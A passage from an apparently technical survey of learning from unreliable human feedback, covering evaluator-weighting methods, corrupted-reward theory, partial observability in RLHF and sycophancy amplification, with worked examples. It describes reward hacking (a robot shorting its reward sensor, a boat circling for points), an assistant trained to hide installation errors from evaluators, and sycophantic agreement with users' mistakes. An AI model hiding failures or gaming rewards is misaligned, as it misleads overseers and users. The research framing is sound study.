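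A learner needs enough comparisons from each evaluator to estimate how reliable that evaluator is. In simulations, every method tested lost accuracy as the number of comparisons per evaluator fell, and Crowd-BT declined faster than BoRaEM. BoRaEM's theoretical guarantee covers only scores within 0.1 of zero, where the better item wins at most 55% of the time.

### Dueling bandits with unequal evaluators

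A bandit has to estimate how reliable each evaluator is while it is still choosing which options to compare. *Tackling Biased Evaluators in Dueling Bandits* (Tang, Zhou and Huang, 2025) models a setting where a different evaluator may arrive in each round, and the learner chooses two options to show them. A "biased" evaluator in this model reverses the correct verdict with probability 1 − q. The model doesn't include a preference for long answers.

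If the accuracies are known, the learner groups evaluators who have the same q. Let f be the share of a group's recorded verdicts that favour option i over option j. The estimated probability that i is better is

Σ (2q − 1)(f − (1 − q)) / Σ (2q − 1)²,

where both sums run over the groups. Suppose the true probability is 0.70. A group with q = 0.9 then records 0.66 on average, and a group with q = 0.3 records 0.42. The top of the fraction is 0.8 × 0.56 + (−0.4) × (−0.28) = 0.56 and the bottom is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, so the estimate is 0.70. A group that guesses at random has q = 0.5 and drops out of both sums. However, the formula gives a group with ten verdicts as much say as an equally accurate group with a thousand.

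The learner adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate, averages the results into an upper bound on each option's Borda score, and compares the two options with the highest bounds. Tang and colleagues prove a regret bound proportional to 1/Γ, where Γ is the average of (2q − 1)² and q is an evaluator's accuracy. If every evaluator's accuracy is either 0.9 or 0.1, Γ is 0.64. If every evaluator's accuracy is 0.6, Γ is 0.04 and the bound is 16 times larger. Correcting for the reversals magnifies the random error, as correcting for random flips does.

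The bound probably exaggerates this effect. When all evaluators are equally accurate, the algorithm's own uncertainty margin is proportional to 1/|2q − 1|, so it is only four times wider at an accuracy of 0.6 than at 0.9. The bound also grows as √T, up to a logarithmic factor, which appears to conflict with the earlier lower bound of order T^(2/3) for Borda regret. The bound's dependence on accuracy is therefore more informative than its predicted growth over time.

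If the accuracies are unknown, the learner alternates between estimating the preferences and estimating the evaluators' accuracies, much as Dawid and Skene do. It weights an evaluator's record on each pair in proportion to (2p − 1)², where p is the current preference estimate for that pair, so it learns most about an evaluator from lopsided pairs and nothing from evenly matched ones. Another term keeps each new accuracy estimate close to a reference value, so that a few surprising verdicts can't change it abruptly. The regret bound has the same order as before, plus an error term for rounds in which the approximate margins fail.

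Tang and colleagues report that, in experiments, the algorithms reduced regret by up to 86.9% compared with the baselines. The advantage was larger when evaluators reversed more verdicts and when the options were more alike.

### Weighting annotators when training a chatbot

RE-PO applies the same idea to language models. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that each annotator records the correct preference with probability q. If the current policy gives the recorded verdict a probability of p, the probability that the label is correct is

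confidence = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Training then counts the label partly for the recorded winner and partly for the loser, in proportion to this confidence. Each annotator's q moves towards the average confidence in their labels.

A label then affects the scores as it would under the likelihood correction for flipped labels with ε = 1 − q, so labels that are very improbable under the policy have little effect. RE-PO's contribution is to estimate q during training, so the developer doesn't have to know the flip rate.

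Cao and colleagues combined the method with DPO and three related losses. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares their answers with a reference model's. These are the win rates after a correction for length:

| Loss | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with RE-PO | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| IPO | 30.8% | 32.9% | 43.6% | 48.3% |
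| SimPO | 28.3% | 30.4% | 44.5% | 46.9% |
| CPO | 26.3% | 27.6% | 35.9% | 40.1% |

RE-PO improved all eight results, although label smoothing did better in two cases. The unbiased loss of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues scored 28.1% and 37.3%, slightly worse than plain DPO on both models. RE-PO's seven-point gain for DPO on Mistral fell to between 1.6 and 4.9 points with other starting values of q or other speeds of adjustment.

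The data for these runs didn't identify the annotators, so RE-PO treated all the labels as coming from one person and estimated a single flip rate. A second experiment used MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, and estimated a separate rate for each. Compared with plain DPO, the win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from telling the annotators apart.

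Huang and colleagues estimate the annotators' error rates before training starts. Their method, RGPO, uses the estimates to choose a winner for each pair and discards pairs that it classifies as ties. It then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. With the scaling coefficient set to 1, a pair gets a weight of 0.51 if five equally reliable annotators split three to two, and 0.88 if they are unanimous.

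On MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO from 35.6% to 38.3%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, the win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the length-corrected win rate rose from 50.8% to 52.0%, but the Arena-Hard win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

Most of the improvement came from the reliability estimates. Without them, Llama's two win rates were 35.8% and 42.5%, close to plain DPO's. Without the agreement weights, they were 37.5% and 45.4%. Part of the benefit may come from removing doubtful pairs, since dropping the pairs annotators felt least confident about raised the Arena-Hard score to 45.2%.

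RGPO also improved most results on HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues treated everyone who gave the first rating of a pair as one annotator, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. The six resulting "annotators" had different rating habits, but the reliability estimated for each may describe a mixture of people.

### Everyone right or everyone wrong

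The learner can't work out from votes alone whether a group of evaluators is mostly right or mostly wrong. In the example with X, Y and Z, the agreement rates of 74%, 58% and 56% imply that (2q − 1)² is 0.64 for X, so X's accuracy is either 0.9 or 0.1. If it is 0.1, the accuracies of Y and Z must be 0.2 and 0.4. This solution predicts the same votes as the first but reverses every answer the learner had inferred.

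The steepness model has the same problem. Its predictions depend only on β times the score gap, so reversing the sign of every score and every β leaves them unchanged. Shejole and colleagues rescale the scores to a standard size, which removes a related ambiguity about scale but does not determine the sign.

The learner therefore needs an assumption or outside information. Starting from the majority vote assumes that most evaluators are reliable. RE-PO starts with q at 0.9 and with a chatbot that already gives reasonable answers. Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO recovers the true reliabilities if the policy's probabilities are exactly right, but warn that a badly misaligned starting model could lead it to trust the wrong labels. In the Pac-Man experiment by Yamagata and colleagues, the game's score provided the outside information. With eight trainers whose accuracies ranged from 0.2 to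 0.9, the accuracy estimates all converged to the true values.

A few trusted answers are enough to tell whether an evaluator is usually right or usually wrong. If the evaluator's accuracy is either 0.9 or 0.1, each match with a trusted answer multiplies the odds on 0.9 by nine, so three matches turn even odds into 729 to 1. Estimating how reliable evaluators are can take more trusted answers.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study chatbot users who choose between answers from two different models, A and B. In their model, a user picks A's answer with probability

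1/2 + η(μ − 1/2),

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would prefer A, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. A user who picks A 60% of the time might be fully attentive, with μ = 0.6. But the same record would result if μ were 1 and the user's attentiveness were only 0.2. Cai and Li suggest that experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ. With 50 labels and a true μ of 0.6, however, the 95% margin of error is about 0.14, which is larger than A's lead of 0.1. The approach works better when one model is clearly stronger.

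### When a minority looks unreliable

All these methods assume that each comparison has one right answer, or that each item has one true score. When people differ in taste, the methods can treat a minority's preferences as errors.

Suppose 80 of 100 annotators prefer brief answers and 20 prefer detailed ones, and each chooses their preferred kind 90% of the time. Plain Bradley-Terry puts brief answers 1.05 log-odds ahead, because they receive 74% of the votes. The steepness model can fit the votes exactly by giving the majority a β of 1 and the minority a β of −1. Brief answers are then 2.2 log-odds ahead, the same lead as if the minority had never voted. The negative β makes the model count the minority's votes for detailed answers as support for brief ones.

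The minority can also lose its influence on other questions. Suppose half the comparisons concern length and half concern facts, and everyone is right about facts 90% of the time. A model that estimates one accuracy per person would rate members of the minority at 0.5, the average of 0.9 on facts and 0.1 on length, and so give their votes no weight, even on facts. Estimating accuracy separately for each kind of question would avoid this, and Yamagata and colleagues suggest a similar extension for trainers who are unreliable only in certain situations.

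RGPO leaves out many disputed pairs by classifying them as ties. It classifies 29% of pairs as ties on MultiPref and 32% on HelpSteer2, compared with 12% on each under simple voting. Some of these pairs may be hard to judge, but on others two groups may have clear and opposite preferences. The trained model learns nothing about either group's preference from the discarded pairs.

A low reliability score can reflect too little data rather than an unusual opinion. Huang and colleagues found that most MultiPref annotators with scores below 0.4 had labelled very few pairs. Even when the right answers are known, an accuracy estimate from five labels has a standard deviation of about 0.18 for someone whose true accuracy is 0.8. Pulling such estimates towards the group average reduces the risk of discounting people because they have labelled few pairs.

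Developers can check whether dissenters are careless or simply disagree with the majority. In the example above, two members of the minority agree on length 82% of the time, whereas two random clickers agree 50% of the time. People with a stable minority taste should also give the same verdict when they see the same pair again, and do well on questions with checkable answers. These checks can't rule out a coordinated group that misreports on purpose, because its members can pass all of them.

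If the task has a factual answer, such as which person is older, the learner can reasonably discount evaluators who are often wrong. For matters of taste, it can treat disagreements as differing interests to balance. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) does this by maximising Nash social welfare, the product of the users' benefits. Suppose one option gives two users benefits of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.45. The first has the higher average, but the second has the higher product, 0.225 against 0.09.

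In the paper's experiments, this approach reduced inequality between users compared with maximising the average. But regret must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), and the method assumes that every user's choices reflect a real interest. It would therefore treat a spammer as equally entitled to a good outcome, whereas BoRaEM would ignore the spammer.

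## When can no update rule recover the right answer?

Like votes, ratings of any kind can't by themselves show whether a group of evaluators is mostly right or mostly wrong. Without an assumption about how ratings relate to the truth, a learner can collect them forever and still not know which option is best. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*.

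### Two opposite worlds with the same ratings

In their model, each action takes the learner to a state, meaning a situation it can be in. State s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, but the learner observes only

observed reward = g_s(R(s)),

where g_s describes how the rating goes wrong in that state. In an honest state, g_s(x) = x. One of their examples is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that g_s(x) = 1 whatever the true reward. A real case is a boat-racing game in which the learner circled a lagoon hitting the same targets, which earned it a high score while it lost every race.

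The learner knows neither R nor g, and its regret is calculated from true rewards. If every R and every g are possible, then by the theorem any learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner.

The proof pairs each world with its mirror image. Replace every true reward R(s) with 1 − R(s) and every function g_s(x) with g_s(1 − x). The observed reward in the mirror world is then

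g_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = g_s(R(s)),

exactly as before. The learner therefore sees the same history in both worlds and acts in the same way. If its true rewards over T rounds add up to G in the first world, they add up to T − G in the mirror world. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any learner could get in the first world. The highest total in the mirror world is then T − m, and the learner's regrets are:

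- M − G in the first world
- (T − m) − (T − G) = G − m in the mirror world

The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them is at least (M − m)/2. M − m is also the regret of the worst possible learner in the first world. Applying the argument to the world where M − m is largest proves the theorem.

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 0.8 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. These ratings could come from either of two worlds. In the first, the kitchen is really worth 0.8 and the shower 0.1. In the second, the kitchen is worth 0.2 and the shower 0.9. Over 100 rounds, a robot that always chooses the shower has a regret of 70 in the first world and zero in the second, and one that always chooses the kitchen has the reverse. A robot that tosses a coin every round has an expected regret of 35 in both worlds, and no strategy has a lower worst-case expected regret. More rounds don't help, because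 they only repeat the same two ratings.

This result doesn't apply to the bandit guarantees in earlier sections because they limit the total corruption C. Here, over 100 rounds, C would be 90 in the first world and 60 in the second, far too large for those guarantees to be useful.

### Expecting corruption is not enough

Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier. The learner can reach every state and stay there, and only two states are corrupt. High rewards are common, with at least half of the states worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth worth 0.9 or more, and so on. Even then, an ordinary learner that maximises observed reward and a Bayesian learner that treats observed rewards purely as evidence about the true ones can both lose almost the maximum in every round.

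Suppose there are six states with observed rewards of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, the Bayesian learner settles on the state with the highest expected true reward under its beliefs, say the sixth. But the observations would be the same if the sixth state's true reward were 1/6 and the first's were 1. The learner would still settle on the sixth state, and would lose 5/6 per round compared with choosing the best state, or 0.99 in the same setup with 100 states.

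A prior that discounts perfect scores doesn't solve the problem. If it leads the learner to settle on the fifth state instead, the learner will be wrong in another possible world, where the fifth state is worth 1/6 and the first is worth 1. Unlike a learner with a misspecified model, this one includes the true world among its hypotheses, but it never receives evidence that favours that world over the others.

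This is a worst-case result, and the learner loses heavily only in a world to which its prior assigned low probability. If the prior matches how often each kind of corruption occurs, no other learner does better on average. The worst case still matters because a learner that searches for high ratings tends to find states where they are too high.

### Values or errors?

An evaluator who keeps choosing longer answers may value length, or may value quality and mistake length for it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't tell us which, even with unlimited observations. They model a person as a reward function, which represents their values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and contains all their biases. Any reward function can fit any behaviour, because the planner could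 produce the observed actions whatever the reward function is.

Scientists usually deal with such an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person values nothing and acts out of fixed habit.
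- The person values doing exactly what they do, and always takes the best action.
- The person values not doing what they do, and always takes the worst action.

Any program that specifies an explanation fitting the behaviour can be extended to print that behaviour by running the planner on the reward function. A few more lines then turn the behaviour into any of these three explanations. In a reasonable programming language, each of the three is therefore at most a few lines longer than the shortest explanation that fits.

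By the same reasoning, if a person's behaviour fits certain values and a certain planner, it also fits the opposite values and a planner that works against whatever values it is given. A program that minimises a quantity doesn't need to be longer than one that maximises it, so favouring simpler explanations doesn't distinguish what someone wants from what they want to avoid.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue, but don't prove, that the explanation people would accept as reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. A full account would have to quantify every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person may change their mind when someone rewords the question.

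One reply is that a complex explanation can still be the shortest available. If behaviour comes from values and biased planning, the shortest program that reproduces it might have to simulate both. The three absurd explanations would then have to contain that program, which would make them slightly longer. The argument against simplicity also seems too strong, because it would equally imply that simplicity can't help physicists separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions, since a "law" that merely lists every event also fits the data.

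The comparison with physics is limited because a learner that acts on people's behalf has to separate their values from their errors, which isn't necessary for predicting what they will do. The reply also doesn't affect the result about reversed values, where the two explanations are about equally long however complex humans are. So the stronger claim remains open, but the weaker one is enough to show that the learner needs an assumption that doesn't come from observation.

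Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about each other's mistakes, so people must already share some of these assumptions. One such assumption, built into the Boltzmann model of human choice, is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This assumption rules out reversed values, but it also makes the learner treat an evaluator's consistent taste for long answers as a real preference.

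### A bias that all evaluators share

Companies usually test a reward model on verdicts held out of training. If those verdicts come from the same evaluators who supplied the training verdicts, a model scores higher when it has learned their bias. In the earlier example of a bias towards longer answers, a reward model that prefers the longer answer matches 60% of new verdicts, while one that ranks the two answers correctly matches only 40%.

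Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk raise this problem in their framework for auditing how strain affects raters. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from people under strain, and strain raises their probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by 0.15. The overall probability then rises by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. For an evenly matched pair, that moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.53, which adds 0.12 to the score gap that a Bradley-Terry model learns.

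Shared working conditions also make such a shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters give one label each and work in groups of 200, a correlation of 0.1 between labels within a group makes the 1,000 labels only as informative as about 48 independent ones. The average then has a standard error of about 0.07, more than twice the shift. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

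The framework's hypothesis is that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that validate the user's feelings immediately and are slow to turn to advice. It makes five predictions:

1. Raters' preference for such answers grows with their exposure to distressing material.
2. Models trained on their labels show the pattern most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on factual questions.
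3. Models trained by different groups of raters under different conditions differ most on the distressing prompts.
4. Affected models validate far more than they redirect when a user is in distress.
5. On prompts at the border between emotional support and refusal, affected models engage more and refuse less.

Ordinary training for a warm tone should instead raise warmth about equally on all prompts. Outsiders can't test the first prediction, because doing so requires the companies' records of individual raters.

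The proposed pilot study would compare three successive versions of the open model Tulu 3 8B on 200 prompts with five answers each. It would test whether the measurements are reliable and whether they vary with the type of prompt. It wouldn't test whether strain caused the differences, which would require rater records or controlled experiments. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for the model's training, so the pilot might detect a style passed on from an AI judge.

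Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk don't establish that strain changes RLHF labels or that any existing model shows its effects. Most of the evidence they cite about strain comes from content moderation, and little comes from preference ranking. Researchers could look for any such effect by comparing labels from early and late in a shift, or from before and after a run of disturbing material. These comparisons can reveal only a bias that varies, because one that affects all raters equally at all times couldn't be detected from the labels.

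### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Even an unbiased evaluator can give misleading feedback about events they didn't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies RLHF with evaluators who see only part of what a system does and infer the rest from their beliefs. The learner fits its reward model as if the evaluators had seen everything.

In one example, an AI assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. Installing CUDA as well brings the total to 11, while a failed attempt brings it to −4. The assistant can also run the installation with error messages switched off, in which case a failure brings the total to −5. The evaluator sees only the log.

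If only the drivers appear in the log, the assistant may have stopped there or may have hidden a failure. An evaluator who considers these equally likely would value the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 of a visible failure. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the average values are as follows.

| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the evaluator |
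|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training on this evaluator's comparisons teaches the assistant to hide errors. A fairly suspicious evaluator would teach it the same thing, because hiding an error looks better to the evaluator than a visible failure as long as they put the chance of a hidden failure below 5/6. In simulations, the assistant's behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted.

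If the evaluator is more suspicious, the assistant can instead learn to attempt an installation it should skip. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the drivers. An evaluator who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure assigns stopping a value of −4.4. Attempting the installation and showing any errors has a true value of −2.5, which looks better, so the assistant learns to do that.

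Lang and colleagues call the first pattern deceptive inflation, in which the policy looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more. They call the second overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value so that the evaluator underestimates it less. They prove that at least one of these patterns must appear if each state always produces the same observation and training leads to a policy that looks best but isn't. The patterns are measured relative to a truly optimal policy that doesn't look best. The result also applies to DPO.

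A learner that knows what the evaluator saw and believed can correct for some of this by looking for values that would explain the verdicts given those beliefs, instead of assuming that the evaluator saw everything. But some values may remain undetermined. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether error messages were on or off, so the verdicts depend only on an average of the two cases' values. If the evaluator considers the cases equally likely, a value of 11 for both leads to the same verdicts as −78 with messages on and 100 with them off. A learner that adopts the second pair of values will switch error messages off.

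Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four simulated settings, two of them based on the CUDA example. Standard RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four, and the corrected version chose the best policy in three. It failed in the setting shown in the table, where it still hid errors. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because in that setting, too, the verdicts hadn't determined all the values.

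When the verdicts do determine all the values, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in what the learner infers. The main difficulty is finding out what the evaluator believes, since beliefs differ between people and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what evaluators expect about the few features that matter to them. Developers could also combine many evaluations that take little effort with a few more demanding ones in which the evaluator sees everything.

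### Trusted ratings and other points of view

Trusted ratings give the learner direct evidence of how ordinary ratings relate to the truth. In the example of the slant towards length, about 90 comparisons by evaluators without the slant would be enough to show that they prefer the shorter answer, because the 95% margin of error would then equal the shorter answer's lead of 0.1. If there are also many ordinary verdicts on the same pair, the learner can estimate the slant from the difference between the two groups, to within about 0.4 log-odds. It could then correct every other comparison, if the slant is the same everywhere.

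Trusted ratings are expensive, and someone has to decide whom to trust. That decision is a normative assumption, because it defines whose judgement counts as correct. Additional experts from the same company may share the bias they are supposed to reveal.

Decoupled feedback gives the learner information about states other than the one it is in. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the value of showering only while it is in the shower, where its sensor is broken. With decoupled feedback, it could learn that value by asking someone in the kitchen.

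Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with two states worth either 0 or 1, of which at most one is corrupt. An ordinary learner observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true values could be 0 and 1, but if one reading is false, they could also be 0 and 0 or 1 and 1. Suppose instead that each state provides ratings of both states, and both sets of ratings are 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. The true values must then be 0 and 1, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

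More generally, suppose that at most k states give false ratings. The learner can find all the true rewards if each state is rated either by a state known to be safe or by more than 2k different states. In the second case, most of the ratings are true, so a majority vote is always right. When k is 2, ratings from five different states are enough. Under the same conditions, the Bayesian learner that earlier lost almost the maximum has an average regret per round that approaches zero.

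Whether these conditions hold depends on where feedback can come from. A supervisor in the laboratory can evaluate almost any state, and stories can describe a state from almost anywhere. Watching a person act is less reliable because their choices mainly reveal the value of states they could soon reach. If the learner misperceives the person's actions in one state and has no other evidence about that state, it can still settle there by mistake.

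The guarantee also assumes that errors depend on where the learner is, not on what the evaluator is judging. This assumption is reasonable for a broken sensor but fails for people who overrate long answers, because they make the same mistake wherever the learner is when it asks them. Everitt and colleagues say that people's systematic errors probably need different assumptions.

### Looking for ratings that stand out

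A learner can also detect false ratings without a trusted source if it knows that similar states have similar true rewards. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them, on a scale chosen by the designer. It also assumes that corrupt ratings break this rule more than honest ones do. The algorithm marks states as corrupt, starting with the one whose rating breaks the rule most, until the remaining ratings are consistent. It then gives each corrupt state the lowest value that the rule allows, given the remaining ratings.

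One test of the detection method used two five-by-five grids in which a few squares showed a reward of 11 but were really worth 6. An ordinary learner settled on those squares and collected a true reward of 48. A learner using the method collected 64, the same as one that saw the true rewards, but needed about twice as many attempts. The method depends on errors that stand out from their surroundings. When an evaluator prefers longer answers, the error grows gradually with each extra sentence, so answers of similar length have similar errors and none stands out.

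### Choosing at random among good options

A learner that can't tell which ratings are false can still avoid relying on the single highest one. A quantilising learner, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, chooses at random among all the options rated above some threshold. Everitt and colleagues analyse this rule under the same easy conditions in which the Bayesian learner failed.

Suppose at most ten of 1,000 states are corrupt, and at least 100 have a true reward of 0.9 or more. A learner that picks the highest-rated state may get a corrupt one with a true reward of zero. A learner that picks at random from the states rated 0.9 or more gets a corrupt state at most about 10% of the time. Its average true reward is therefore at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and its regret per round is at most 0.19.

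A lower threshold reduces the chance of a corrupt state but also lowers the reward the learner can count on. If a share c of the states is corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √c, and the regret per round is at most

1 − (1 − √c)².

This is about 0.06 when 0.1% of the states are corrupt, 0.53 when 10% are, and 0.91 when half are. The rule therefore suits rare errors, such as a few exploitable bugs in an automated grader, but offers little protection against a bias that affects every long answer.

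The learner has to choose at random among states rather than actions, because most actions may lead to the corrupt state. Suppose one action leads to an uncorrupted state with a reward just below 1, while 99 actions lead to a corrupt state where the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is 0. A learner that usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and otherwise acts at random will spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state. A quantilising learner chooses at random between the two states, so it picks the uncorrupted one half the time.

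Everitt and colleagues also compared the rules on a small grid with one corrupt square and up to four good squares, each worth 0.9. With four good squares, a standard learner averaged a true reward of 0.01, while the quantilising learner averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With one good square, the quantilising learner's average ranged from 0.05 to 0.38. The results varied widely between runs because each run depended on which square the learner happened to pick.

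The simple rule requires the learner to visit every state and be able to stay in the one it chooses. Everitt and colleagues give a version without these requirements, but they call it impractical because it has to evaluate every possible policy. Choosing at random among policies with high ratings would be easier, but it would fail if most of them got their ratings from the same corrupt state.

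## What happens when a policy is optimised hard against biased feedback?

Choosing at random among highly rated options gives up some reward to avoid relying on the single highest rating. RLHF does the opposite as τ, the weight of the KL penalty, shrinks: it shifts more probability to the highest-scoring answers. A small bias in the scores can then become a large bias in behaviour.

### How optimisation magnifies a gap

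The optimal policy under a KL penalty weights each answer's starting probability by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a user makes a mistake, and half of the starting policy's answers agree with it while the other half correct it. If agreement earns 0.5 more reward, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e^(0.5/τ). The share of agreeing answers becomes 62% at τ = 1, 73% at τ = 0.5 and 95% at τ = 1/6.

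A Bradley-Terry model learns a score gap of 0.5 when evaluators prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time. At τ = 1, the policy agrees as often as evaluators prefer agreement, and at smaller values of τ it agrees far more often. Lowering τ also amplifies weaker biases. In the earlier example of raters under strain, based on the work of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a score gap of only 0.12 turns an even split into a 67–33 split at τ = 1/6.

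The result also depends on the starting policy. If only 1% of its answers agree with the mistake, a gap of 0.5 raises that share to 17% at τ = 1/6.

### When does training increase agreement?

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied belief even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation increases it. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's mistake and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g under the optimised policy is the starting policy's average of g × e^(r/τ), divided by its average of e^(r/τ). Subtracting the starting average of g gives

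change in agreement = Cov(g, e^(r/τ)) / average of e^(r/τ),

where the covariance and the average are over the starting policy's answers. Agreement therefore increases exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average e^(r/τ) than correcting ones.

When τ is large, e^(r/τ) is close to 1 + r/τ, and the change is approximately

p(1 − p) × (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of correcting answers) / τ,

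where p is the starting share of agreeing answers. Under weak optimisation, the direction of the change depends only on this gap between the two means. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the starting policy nearly always gives the same kind of answer.

Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 5%, which are excellent, score 5. Correcting answers average only 0.25, so weak optimisation favours agreement, raising its share from 50% to 53% at τ = 4. Stronger optimisation favours the excellent corrections, so agreement's share falls to 25% at τ = 1 and below 1% at τ = 0.5. In the same way, a few agreeing answers with very high scores could make a policy sycophantic even if corrections score higher on average.

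Best-of-N selection draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If an answer scores higher than a share u of the starting policy's answers, selection multiplies its probability by N × u^(N−1). With N = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, while one at the median is almost never selected. Agreeing answers become more common if their average value of u^(N−1) is higher than that of other answers.

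### From the raters' bias to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap back to the raters using mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. Their bias statistic is the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over mixed pairs. If a Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' preferences exactly, this statistic equals the gap between the mean rewards.

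The average log-odds can be negative even if raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% endorse something dangerous and win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed comparisons, but the average log-odds are

0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595) = −0.09.

Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap can be negative at any win rate below 100%, because a rare loss by a large margin can outweigh many narrow wins.

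In this example, a negative mean gap does little to stop optimisation from increasing agreement. If half the starting answers agree, agreement falls only while τ is above about 10. At τ = 1 it rises to 57%, because optimisation nearly eliminates the dangerous answers and favours the other answers that agree. A developer who checks only the mean gap could miss this increase.

When the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit, the learned reward is the nearest approximation to the raters' preferences, and the statistic can have the opposite sign to the reward gap. In one example by Shapira and colleagues, the statistic is +0.32 but the reward gap is −0.07. They prove that a positive statistic still guarantees a positive gap if the statistic is large enough compared with the model's error on mixed pairs. If all the probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and the model is off by 0.02 on average, the statistic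 must exceed 0.22 for the guarantee to hold.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but don't test this.

### Testing the prediction

The experiments used factual questions from SycophancyEval, a collection of prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's first answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones by giving a chatbot different instructions. They then scored all the answers with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

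Agreeing answers had the higher mean reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all the reward models, regardless of size. Some of the gap may reflect style, because the instructions for agreeing answers may also have produced a more encouraging tone, and the researchers didn't control for tone or length.

They then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different chatbot. As N increased, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative one, as predicted. They used the same reward model to measure the gaps and select the answers, so the test mainly shows that a gap measured on one chatbot's answers carries over to another's. The second chatbot was also more sycophantic after other developers had trained it with reinforcement learning than before. This fits the theory, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

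### The smallest correction

Shapira and colleagues also look for the least disruptive way to stop optimisation from increasing sycophancy. Of all policies that agree with a user's mistake no more often than the starting policy does, they find the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum. It results from subtracting a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer:

penalty = τ × log(m₁ / m₀),

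where m₁ is the starting policy's average of e^(r/τ) over agreeing answers and m₀ is its average over correcting answers. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, no penalty is needed. In the first example the penalty is 0.5, which brings agreement back to 50%. The correction doesn't alter the relative probabilities of answers within either group, and it doesn't remove any sycophancy that the starting policy already had.

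The penalty requires a detector that recognises agreement, and the developer also needs to know when the user is wrong, or the penalty would discourage the policy from agreeing with users who are right. Suppose the detector raises no false alarms but misses one in ten of the agreeing answers the policy gives before optimisation. With a gap of 0.5 and τ = 1/6, optimisation multiplies the ratio of missed answers to corrections by 20. Agreement still rises to 74%, and the detector now misses about 69% of the agreeing answers.

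Shapira and colleagues warn that optimisation could exploit a detector's errors in this way. They didn't test their correction, but cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

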